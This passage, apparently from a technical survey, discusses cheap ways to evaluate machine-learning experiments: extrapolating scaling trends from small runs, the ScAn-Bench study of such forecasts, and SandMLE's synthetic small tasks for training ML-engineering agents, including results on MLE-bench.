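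One change, adding film genres to the inputs of a recommender based on the language model Llama, made the recommendations worse in small runs but better at full scale. The trend predicted this reversal. It also correctly predicted that adding genres to a recommender based on another language model, Qwen, would make the full-scale results worse. The method failed with a very small version of Qwen, whose results stopped following a power law once the genres were included. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to handle the longer inputs. The method also treats the original model's full-scale loss as exactly known, so its stated uncertainty leaves out the random variation in that loss.

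The cost depends on what the evaluator shrinks. If model and data shrink together, a half-scale run costs about a quarter as much as a full one, and the five runs together cost

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55

of a full run. If only the data shrink, as in a curtailed experiment, the cost is

0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5

full runs, and it would be cheaper to run the full test. An evaluator who keeps the model at full size would need much shorter runs. Training at 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of the full length costs 30% of a full run, for example, but requires a much longer extrapolation.

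*ScAn-Bench* (2026) examines how reliable such long extrapolations are. Its developers trained more than 1,000 language models and as many models that link images with text, saving thousands of intermediate results. They used these to build a program that predicts the outcome of new training runs within seconds, so researchers can try out forecasting methods with little computing. The forecasts had to extend to runs with 20 times the computing of the largest run allowed, close to the 24-fold gap between Wijaya's 5-minute and 2-hour runs.

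In *ScAn-Bench*, no combination of a method for choosing the runs and a method for fitting the trend was best for both image-and-text models and language models. When a search method chose the runs by concentrating on promising settings, a formula that levels off gave better forecasts for the image-and-text models, while a plain power law was more accurate for the language models. The search method also led to poor forecasts of the best model size, because its runs were too similar to show the overall trend. An evaluator who fits trends therefore has to check them against full runs as carefully as they would check a single short run. *ScAn-Bench* uses fairly small models and forecasts the best result for a given amount of computing, so it doesn't show how well a trend would rank agents' solutions.

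### Small tasks built from scratch

A benchmark developer can design a new experiment that is small from the start instead of shortening an existing one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* to train agents by reinforcement learning, which requires thousands of attempts. They argue against cutting down existing datasets because this breaks the fixed test sets and makes the established leaderboard scores meaningless as a standard.

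The objection is sound for competitions. A score that would have won a medal with four million training examples is a poor guide to what a good solution should achieve with 200. The objection applies much less to the tests in AutoExperiment, because the evaluator runs the reference solution on the same reduced data and doesn't need a published score. An evaluator can also avoid the problem in a ranking test by retraining the baseline on the reduced data.

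The SandMLE system starts from 60 MLE-bench competitions and uses language models to create new, similarly structured tasks. For example, a model might turn a competition about recognizing animals into a task about road damage. For that task, the system generates pictures of roads, sets a hidden rule that links the severity of the damage to the share of edge pixels in each picture, and adds some blur as noise. It also trains several simple models to set the score needed for each medal. It discards any task in which those scores are out of order or a random submission beats the highest one.

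This produced 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, compared with an average of about four million in the original competitions. Running a program took 14 seconds on average instead of 196, which is more than 13 times faster.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on these small tasks and then tested them on 22 full-size MLE-bench competitions. ReAct is the agent software they used in training, and the other two programs were new to the models:

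| Model | Agent software | Medals before training | Medals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

With only 22 competitions, gains of one to three medals could each be partly luck. One combination didn't improve, but none got worse. On MLE-Dojo, a separate set of 62 competitions, the score relative to human competitors also rose in all four combinations tested. The largest gain was from 29.1 to 38.6 and the smallest from 37.7 to 37.9. So practice on tiny datasets seems to teach skills that are useful on large ones.

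The small tasks still can't replace a curtailed test. A task about invented road damage has no full-length version to check its verdict against, and it can't show whether an agent's code for some other experiment is correct. Such tasks might, however, rank agents by general skill. Zhou and colleagues compared four models on 64 of them, and the ranking matched the order the researchers expected, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 far ahead and GPT-4o-mini last. But a random order would match 1 time in 24, and the middle two models had similar win rates, 39.9% and 35.6%. A stronger check would rank many agents of similar ability on both the small tasks and the full-size competitions.
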